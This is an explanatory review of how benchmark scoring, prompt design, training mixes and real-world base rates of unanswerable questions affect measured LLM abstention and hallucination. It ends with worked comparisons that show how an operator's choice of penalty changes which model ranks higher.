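If a wrong answer loses λ marks, a more cautious model outscores a more accurate one only when the gap in the share of questions answered (s) is more than (1 + λ)/λ times the gap in accuracy (c). At λ = 1 this factor is 2. In Kalai and colleagues' silent condition, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points in accuracy and by 26 points in the share of questions answered, slightly more than the 24-point gap Opus needed to outscore it. With a deduction of a quarter of a mark, the factor is 5, and Opus would have needed a gap of more than 60 points.

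For the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in 2024, the rank correlation between plain accuracy and the penalised score falls from 0.79 at λ = 0.25 to 0.45 at λ = 1, with the models' replies held fixed. At λ = 0.25, the four most accurate models keep their places, but GPT-4o-mini drops from fifth to last because it answered 99% of the questions and got 91% wrong. Even when the correlation across a long list of models is high, the two that a buyer is choosing between can therefore swap places, especially if one declines to answer far more often than the other.

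## Experiments that change the examples and answer options a model sees

An evaluator can tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer in one sentence, but usually doesn't tell it what share of the questions are unanswerable. If the model gets each question in a fresh conversation, it can't observe that share either. Adding 900 unanswerable questions to a test of 100 then changes the model's score but not its replies to the original 100.

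A mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can still affect a model's replies in several ways. The prompt may contain worked examples (sample questions with their correct replies), including one where the correct reply is to decline. Several questions may share one conversation, which can reveal that some lack an answer. A list of options may include "unknown" or "none of these", which suggests that this choice is sometimes right. Developers may also have used a mix of questions to train the model or set a confidence cut-off before the test. Researchers have found large effects for most of these, but few experiments test how the size of the effect depends on the share of unanswerable questions.

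### An unanswerable worked example

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 models on RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the clinical referral without seeing the report, so some questions have no answer in it. Of the 614 test questions, 154 (25%) are unanswerable. The model must either copy the answer word for word from the report or mark the question unanswerable.

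The researchers compared a prompt without examples to prompts with one answerable example, two answerable examples, and the same two plus an unanswerable one. In the unanswerable example, the question is about gallbladder stones, but the report describes a bile duct stone in a patient who no longer has a gallbladder.

They scored answers by answer-overlap F1, the measure used for SQuAD 2.0. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's. An exact match scores 1, and an answer with no words in common with the reference scores 0. The overall score also gives 1 for each correct abstention. The table shows averages for the 13 models.

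| Examples in the prompt | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 0.692 |
| One answerable | 18.3% | 10.8% | 0.698 |
| Two answerable | 17.1% | 10.5% | 0.706 |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 14.3% | 14.2% | 0.693 |

The unanswerable example produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. The withdrawn answers had been almost as good as the others, so the models were generally not avoiding bad answers by abstaining. The withdrawn answers had a mean answer-overlap F1 of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for questions the models still answered, and the difference could be due to chance. About three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5.

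In return, the models withdrew 73 false answers to unanswerable questions and gave 18 new ones, a net drop of 55. LLaMA 4 Scout accounts for 34 of the 55. Over-abstention rose in 12 of the 13 models, but false answers fell in only seven.

The average rates give a d′ of about 2.20 before the example and 2.14 after it, so the example made models more likely to abstain but no better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Whether it helps therefore depends on the share of unanswerable questions. The example lowered the overall score on RadQA, but re-weighting the results suggests that it would raise the average score if more than about 49% of the questions were unanswerable. Without Scout, the break-even share is about 63%.

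The unanswerable example was the third and last in the prompt, so Sinha and McDonald can't fully separate the effect of its content from the effect of the number of examples. The first two examples slightly lowered over-abstention, so the number of examples alone is an unlikely explanation. Sinha and McDonald also tested only one unanswerable example, so their results don't show how models would respond if half or nine-tenths of the examples called for abstention.

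### An "unknown" option

Listing "Unknown" as an answer option can have a much larger effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* added it to questions that already had a correct option, so every choice of "Unknown" counted as over-abstention. FLD and FOLIO are logic tests that ask whether a conclusion is true or false, and ARC has four-option science questions.

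| Test and model | Right without "Unknown" | Right with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| ARC, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.4% | 98.8% | 0.2% |

Difficulty doesn't fully explain why the "Unknown" option mattered so little on ARC. LogiQA is a harder four-option test, and GPT-5.4-nano got about half of its questions right, yet the model chose "Unknown" on only 5.6% of all the questions. Lettered options don't explain it either, because relabelling the logic answers as A, B and C left abstention about the same for most models.

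The wording of the option had little effect on abstention. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then removed the option and asked the declined questions again. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer. This is only partly convincing, because a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 66%. With a 66% chance of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.9 points.

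The abstentions also fell mostly on harder questions. With the option present, DeepSeek was right on 92% of the FLD questions it still answered. The option lowered its accuracy across all FLD questions by 25 points. By the formula for the crossing penalty, it also lowers the score at small penalties but raises it at any penalty above about 1.5, such as λ = 2.

The option may also affect abstention by implying that some questions are unanswerable, since a test-taker can reasonably assume that a third option is sometimes correct, whatever it is called. FLD and FOLIO do contain questions whose correct label is "Unknown", but the researchers left them out of this comparison. Telling the model that every conclusion is either true or false would test this explanation. If abstention then fell sharply, the models had probably been responding to an implied share of unanswerable questions.

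### A printed "none" and questions asked together

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions where "none" was sometimes the correct answer. Their method, answer pooling, puts several questions about one passage in the same prompt and combines their answer options into a single list. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, each group had five questions and 20 options, and a model could use each option only once. The researchers then deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions, making 40% of the questions unanswerable. The prompt allowed the reply "none" but didn't say how often it would be correct.

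They also asked the same questions one at a time, with either an instruction that allowed "none" as an answer or an answer option saying that none of the others was correct. The table gives, for six of the 11 models, the percentage of unanswerable questions they answered in each format.

| | Pooled, with instruction | Separate, with instruction | Separate, with printed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
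| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 57.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 93.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |

In the pooled format, the false-answer rate ranged from 17% to almost 100% across the 11 models. With separate questions and a printed option, the rate was lower for every model, but over-abstention was higher for ten of them. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 3.2% of answerable questions in the pooled format and 26.8% with the printed option.

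That comparison changes both how the questions are grouped and how the prompt offers abstention. The middle column separates the two changes. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, most of the drop in false answers came from asking the questions separately. The two small Qwen models improved only when the list included "none", even though the instruction had already allowed that reply. This fits Moon's finding that naming "I abstain" as a reply had more effect than changing the threshold.

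The total effect was more than a shift in readiness to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B's d′ rose from 0.25 in the pooled format to 0.92 with separate questions and the printed option. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained less, as its recall rose by 15.8 points but its over-abstention rate also rose by 12.6 points. The switch therefore reduces Gemini's wrong decisions about whether to answer only when more than about 44% of questions are unanswerable.

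Eltahir and colleagues also varied the proportion of deleted answers in the pooled format. As it rose from 20% to 80%, Gemini 3.6 Flash's false-answer rate changed by 8 percentage points. Under the usual bell-curve model, an ideal decision-maker's rate would fall by 46 points, from about 51% to about 5%. This assumes that the decision-maker knows the proportion, treats false answers and needless abstentions as equally bad, and can tell answerable from unanswerable questions as well as Gemini did at 40% (a d′ of about 1.65).

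The model had much less information than that ideal decision-maker. It saw only five questions at a time, and no one told it which replies were right. Deleting more answers also shortened the list of options, so the share of unanswerable questions wasn't the only thing that changed. The small response is therefore weak evidence that models ignore a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions when they could observe it.

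### Changing the share in the training data

Researchers have varied the share more often in training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) introduced the SUM mathematics problems described earlier and used them in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and set rewards by the one-point convention. The table shows approximate abstention recall for two of their four models, averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions.

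| Unanswerable share in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 20% | 15% |
| 1% | below 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 80% | 15% |
| 30% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |

Recall did not rise steadily with the share of unanswerable questions but jumped at a different share for each model. Between the 0% and 50% mixes, accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If correct abstentions earn credit, both models still score higher with the 50% mix than with the 0% mix once roughly 10% to 12% of the test questions are unanswerable.

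Shi and colleagues argue that the training taught models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, partly because the effect carried over to general questions. After training on the 10% mix, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, up from 1%. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematics problems. A model that declined nearly every general question would produce the same 94%, so the result doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B could tell answerable from unanswerable questions outside mathematics.

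The same share can have almost no effect on a model with different earlier training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer multi-step questions. They used reinforcement learning either from scratch or after supervised training on 5,000 searches by a stronger model. All figures except the net scores are percentages of the test questions.

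| Unanswerable share in training | Right, from scratch | Wrong, from scratch | Declined, from scratch | Net score, from scratch | Declined, after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% | −5.1 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 6.0% | 2.6 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% | 14.3 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% | 13.2 | 1.8% |

When trained from scratch, the model declined more questions as the share of unanswerable questions rose. Raising the share from 20% to 30% led to 12 fewer right answers and about 11 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The 20% share therefore gives a slightly higher net score when the penalty for a wrong answer (λ) is 1, while the 30% share scores higher when λ is above about 1.1.

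When reinforcement learning followed supervised training, the model almost never declined, whatever the share. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens replies a model already gives sometimes, and the supervised model had stopped declining altogether before this stage. Adding refusals to the supervised data didn't steadily increase how often the model declined either. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of those examples, the model declined 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions.

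*Omni-Persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to answer questions about people from images, voices and written profiles. As the unanswerable share of the training data rose from zero to about half, correct answers to answerable questions fell from 43.0% to 24.3% and correct abstentions rose from 0.6% to 63.0%. Before this training, the model scored 34.0% and 39.6% respectively, so training only on answerable questions nearly eliminated its correct abstentions. In a separate experiment, the unanswerable share stayed at 37.5% and only the rewards and penalties for abstentions and errors changed. Correct abstentions ranged from 8.4% to 28.8%.

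Supervised training shows the same trade-off. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) kept the training set at 20,000 questions and changed the proportion whose target reply was "I don't know". Those questions had answers, but the models didn't know them. As that proportion fell, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones, especially on TriviaQA and SciQ, where they knew more of the answers.

Even a small share of unanswerable questions in the training data can affect abstention. *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) trained a model to answer questions about sounds, using data in which about 6.5% of the questions were unanswerable. Without those questions in training, abstention recall fell from 69.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy on the main task hardly changed. The model's remaining ability to abstain probably came partly from the language model's earlier training.

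The type of unanswerable questions can matter more than their share. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), a model trained on questions paired with random passages learned to abstain on those pairs almost perfectly, but its abstention rate dropped to 1.1% when the passages were related to the question. Training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions worked much better on related passages. The model trained on random passages had probably learned to detect when a passage was off topic, which doesn't help when the passage is related to the question.

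### Cut-offs and the best training share

Developers also build a particular mix of answerable and unanswerable questions into a system when they tune it for the highest score. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for banks, compares training data with unanswerable shares from 10% to 30%. A share of 22% gave the best balance, and above 26% the system declined too many answerable questions. But the best share depends on how often customers ask questions that the documents can't answer and how much each kind of error harms the bank, so 22% isn't a general recommendation.

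A cut-off has the same limitation. Sinha and McDonald tried keeping a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. They chose the number that maximised the overall score on half of the reports, then tested it on the other half. Without worked examples, this rule lowered the false-answer rate by 4.0 points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point. Those changes reduce the total number of errors only when more than about 20% of the questions are unanswerable. RadQA is just above that level, at 25%. On a test where 5% of the questions are unanswerable, the same rule would add more errors than it removed, and a developer tuning on that test would probably require fewer models to have answered.

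### An experiment that would isolate the share

No published experiment seems to vary only the share of unanswerable questions in a prompt or conversation, keeping the answer options and the number of examples fixed. Such an experiment could use four versions of a test, with unanswerable shares of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Each version would have 10,000 questions, drawn from the same pools of answerable and unanswerable questions. All four would include the same 1,000 answerable questions, and the three versions with unanswerable questions would have 1,000 of those in common. Comparing replies to these shared questions would show whether the model's behavior changed with the share.

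The evaluator would run each version with and without a sentence giving the true share of unanswerable questions. Without that sentence, replies to the shared questions in fresh conversations should differ only by chance, so these runs show how much random variation to expect. With it, a model that uses the information should become more cautious as the share rises. For the question in the earlier Bayes' rule example, the model's estimate of the chance that there is no answer should rise from 20% at a share of 10% to 95% at a share of 90%.

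A second set of runs would put 20 questions in each conversation, again with and without the sentence, to test whether the model can infer the mix on its own. The evaluator would have to place the shared questions at random positions, because the model has more evidence about the mix by the later questions. In some conversations, the evaluator would reveal the correct replies to earlier questions, turning those questions into worked examples, to test whether the model needs feedback. If the rates on the shared questions stayed the same in every run without the sentence, readers could safely re-weight published results for a different share, even when a benchmark asks its questions in batches.

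## How often real questions have no answer, and which share a test should use

To re-weight a test result for a particular use, a reader needs to know what share of the questions there have no answer. Researchers have counted such questions among search queries, forum posts and chatbot conversations. Their estimates vary from under 5% to 76%, largely because they counted different things.

### Search queries paired with a Wikipedia page

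*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used real queries that several people had typed into Google within a short period. The queries kept were eight words or longer, looked like questions, and had a Wikipedia page among the top five results. About 50 annotators then searched that page and found no passage that answered the question in 51% of cases.

That 51% includes questions that the annotators rejected before seeing the page, because they were ambiguous, asked for an opinion or rested on a clear false assumption. It also includes questions whose answer was spread over several paragraphs of the page. Annotators often disagreed. In one published example, 13 of 25 found an answer. The training questions had one annotator each, while the development questions had five and counted as answerable if at least two found an answer. A baseline result in *Challenges in Information-Seeking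 QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) implies that only about 41% of questions were unanswerable under the two-of-five rule.

Asai and Choi also examined 450 questions that every annotator had marked as unanswerable, and sorted them by cause.

| Why the question had no answer | Share of the 450 |
|---|---|
| The page lacked a fact that another source might supply | 25% |
| No single paragraph gave the long explanation needed | 20% |
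| The answer combined facts from several places | 6% |
| The question was ill-defined | 38% |
| The question had a false premise | 3% |
| The annotators had missed an answer on the page | 8% |

A system that can search the whole web and write its own answers could handle most of the first three groups. Only the ill-defined and false-premise questions, 41% of the sample, would clearly remain unanswerable. If the 450 sampled questions are typical, that is about a fifth of all the questions in Natural Questions, whereas half are unanswerable for a system limited to one page. A chatbot could respond to some of the remaining questions, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", by asking what the user wants to know.

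*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) collected questions in 11 languages. The researchers showed people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions they wanted answered, on any subject that came to mind. They then paired each question with the top Google result from Wikipedia in the same language. Asai and Choi put the share of unanswerable questions in the training data at 59.9%.

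The share of unanswerable questions varies widely by language. In the data table in *TyDi QA*, the share with no answer passage runs from 24% for Arabic to 76% for Kiswahili, though the paper's text gives a range of 46% to 82%, which doesn't match. Much of this variation reflects how much each Wikipedia covers. The researchers also removed tables and information boxes from the articles, and Asai and Choi later found some of the missing answers there. Experts who checked Finnish and Russian samples judged 85% of the "no answer" labels correct. All the errors were answers that the annotators had missed, so the true unanswerable shares are probably somewhat lower.

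### False assumptions in forum posts and chats

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) counted questions that assume something untrue, a problem that doesn't depend on which documents are available. The questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For example, one person asked how current is stored in power plants, which don't store it. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted reply and judged whether the reply exposed a false assumption, and a third settled disagreements. They found false assumptions in 26% of 8,466 questions.

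Another team found false assumptions in only 10% of questions on the same forum. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to replies that partly reject an assumption, which they counted and the other team did not. By their own definition, fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions have a false assumption, probably because Google filtered those queries heavily. Correcting a false assumption is useful to the user, so a test has to specify whether a correction counts as an abstention.

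The best recent estimate for chatbots comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They and their lab members labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found false assumptions in about 13%. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), and people may ask today's models different things. The 13% is a share of questions only, and many WildChat messages are not questions. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a fake lawsuit written. The estimate also leaves out questions that are unanswerable for other reasons.

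### What product logs measure

Operators of products that look up documents before answering usually publish how often the product replied. The UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers from official guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that it answered 88% of questions within its scope. Its performance stayed the same over the first 15,000 questions after release, according to *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

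It would be a mistake to read the remaining 12% as the unanswerable share. If q is the fraction of questions a system declines, then q = πr + (1 − π)a, and so

π = (q − a) / (r − a).

If a chatbot declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones, a q of 12% means that about 11% of the questions it receives are unanswerable. If it declines only 40% of the unanswerable ones, the same q means that about 26% are unanswerable. The Government Digital Service has not published these two rates, r and a, for its chatbot. It reports that some questions in the website pilot went unanswered because of how users had phrased them, so the chatbot now asks for clarification.

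*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) has the same limitation. Its system flagged 15% to 20% of the questions on application forms as unanswerable from the student's documents, but no person checked the flags. The share also depends on what the student uploaded. For example, a question about criminal convictions becomes answerable once the relevant record is in the file. *Marcel* (2025), which describes a university's admissions chatbot, traces several abstentions to gaps in the chatbot's knowledge base or the university's website, so an operator can lower the share of unanswerable questions by adding pages.

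These figures don't give a general base rate that a benchmark could adopt. An operator can better estimate its own rate by randomly sampling its users' questions and having people who haven't seen the system's replies judge whether the permitted sources contain the answers. If the true share of unanswerable questions is 13%, a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

### Matched, balanced or mostly unanswerable

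Wang and colleagues argue that questions with false assumptions should be about as common in tests as in real use. Many benchmarks of false assumptions contain far more of these questions than ordinary conversation does, and some contain nothing else, so a method can score well by objecting to everything. The researchers compared plain answering with methods that look for false assumptions first, scoring replies from 1 to 5. They then averaged the scores, giving questions with false assumptions a weight of 13% and other questions 87%. Plain answering had the highest weighted average on all four benchmarks, although it was especially bad at catching false assumptions.

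The checking methods failed because they also rejected true assumptions. Gemini 3 Flash, working without documents, rejected 93% of the false assumptions from questions about cancer, but also 67% of the true ones. A test with only false assumptions would have shown only the first figure.

However, the weighted average treats a lost point as equally harmful on both kinds of question. If a method gains as many points on false assumptions (0.13 of questions) as it loses on ordinary questions (0.87), it breaks even when a point on a false assumption is worth 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7 times as much. That weight is conceivable for advice on cancer treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false assumptions may be more common in medicine and law, and recommend estimating their share separately for each field. A collection such as *MedRedFlag* (2026), with 1,103 patient questions that contain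 false assumptions, can't be used to estimate that share without a count of the patient questions that contain none.

Hamel Husain, who writes guides to evaluating AI products, suggests starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (hamel.dev, 2025). He writes that the exact proportion "isn't critical" and considers the diversity and difficulty of the questions more important. The SQuAD 2.0 experiment in which scores differed by up to 22 points at a constant share of unanswerable questions supports this view.

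His advice on the proportion holds if the evaluator reports results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because changing the mix then changes only the precision of each rate. The advice fails if the evaluator combines them into one pass rate, where a model passes an item by answering an answerable question or declining an unanswerable one. The invented model A, which answers nearly everything, then scores higher than the more cautious model B when fewer than 37.5% of the questions are unanswerable, and lower when more are. An evaluator who had trouble writing enough unanswerable questions could therefore reverse the result by accident.

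*MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how well assistants recall charts and screenshots from earlier in a conversation, pairs 100 answerable questions with 100 unanswerable ones on the same topics. But all 200 concern only six charts or screenshots, so they may give less precise rates than 200 unrelated questions would.

A mostly unanswerable test is useful because the failure of interest may be rare. Suppose a model invents an answer to only 1% of unanswerable questions. A test with 50 of them would show no failures about 60% of the time, while one with 900 would almost certainly show at least one. However, a mostly unanswerable test measures over-caution poorly. The table below gives the 95% margins for model A on three 1,000-question tests. The last column re-weights the results to a use where 5% of questions are unanswerable, with λ = 1.

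| Unanswerable items in the test | Abstention recall | Over-abstention rate | Net score in use, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (matched to the use) | ±13.6 points | ±1.4 points | ±4.4 |
| 500 (balanced) | ±4.3 points | ±1.9 points | ±6.1 |
| 900 (mostly unanswerable) | ±3.2 points | ±4.3 points | ±13.5 |

The matched test gives the most precise net score for that one use, but its estimate of recall is too imprecise to apply to other uses. Going from 500 unanswerable items to 900 narrows the margin on recall by only about a point and more than doubles the margin on the net score. For a public benchmark, whose readers have many uses, the balanced test is the best of the three, as long as its makers publish both rates. A mostly unanswerable test makes sense when false answers are very rare or when another test already measures over-caution well.

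Results in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) show why the answerable items matter. An on-device language model declined 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises (95% interval 22.7 to 40.0) and one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%, interval 0 to 2.0). If 5% of users' questions had false premises, those rates would give an abstention precision of about 71%, meaning that about 71% of the questions the model declined would have false premises. With recall held at 30.9%, the interval for answerable questions would allow a precision anywhere from 45% to 100%.

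### Carrying the rates over to a use

To apply test results to a particular use, an operator needs the model's rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions, its abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions in that use, and the penalty. If 5% of an operator's questions are unanswerable, then 1,900 out of 2,000 have an answer and 100 don't. On those questions, the two invented models would do as follows.

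| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,520 | 1,140 |
| Wrong answers on answerable questions | 285 | 95 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions | 60 | 10 |
| Score per question, λ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Score per question, λ = 5 | −0.10 | 0.31 |

A leads by 0.07 points per question at λ = 1. At λ = 5, B leads by 0.41, and A does worse than a model that declines everything. On a balanced test at λ = 1, B would have led by 0.20, so an operator with that penalty who chose by the test's combined score would have picked the wrong model.

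In this use, 285 of A's 345 errors are wrong answers to answerable questions. When unanswerable questions are this rare, the choice between A and B depends mainly on how often each is wrong on answerable ones. The calculation also assumes that the test's questions resemble users' questions within each class. An operator can check this by scoring both models on a small sample of real questions.

### Who sets the penalty

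The makers of a general benchmark can't know how much harm a wrong answer will do, because that depends on what people do with it. Wen and colleagues let the designer of each system set the thresholds for abstaining. The Government Digital Service published part of its decision in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which states that a partial answer or none is better than misleading information. That puts λ above zero but doesn't give a value.

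An operator can set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, by deciding how likely an answer has to be right before it is worth showing. If that threshold is 80%, λ is 4. GOV.UK Chat's reported accuracy is 90%. If that means 90% of its answers are right, answering is better than staying silent whenever λ is below 9. The true cutoff may be higher than 9, because many of the answers marked inaccurate were only incomplete. When a wrong answer makes someone miss a benefit payment, most of the harm falls on that person, so an operator that counted only the harm to itself would set λ too low.

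Often neither the share nor the penalty is known. Assuming a share of 50% and a penalty of 1 favours B, though these values may look neutral. It is more informative to report the range of shares and penalties over which each model leads. The ranges for the two invented models follow.

| Share of unanswerable questions in use | A leads | B leads | Always abstaining leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | λ below 1.6 | 1.6 to 10.9 | above 10.9 |
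| 13% | λ below 1.1 | 1.1 to 9.2 | above 9.2 |
| 25% | λ below 0.75 | 0.75 to 7.2 | above 7.2 |
| 50% | λ below 0.33 | 0.33 to 4 | above 4 |

An operator who believes that 5% to 25% of questions are unanswerable can choose model A if the penalty λ is below 0.75 and model B if it is between 1.6 and 7.2. A better estimate of the share could change the choice between the two models only if λ is between 0.75 and 1.6. If λ is above 7.2, whether B is worth using at all depends on the share.
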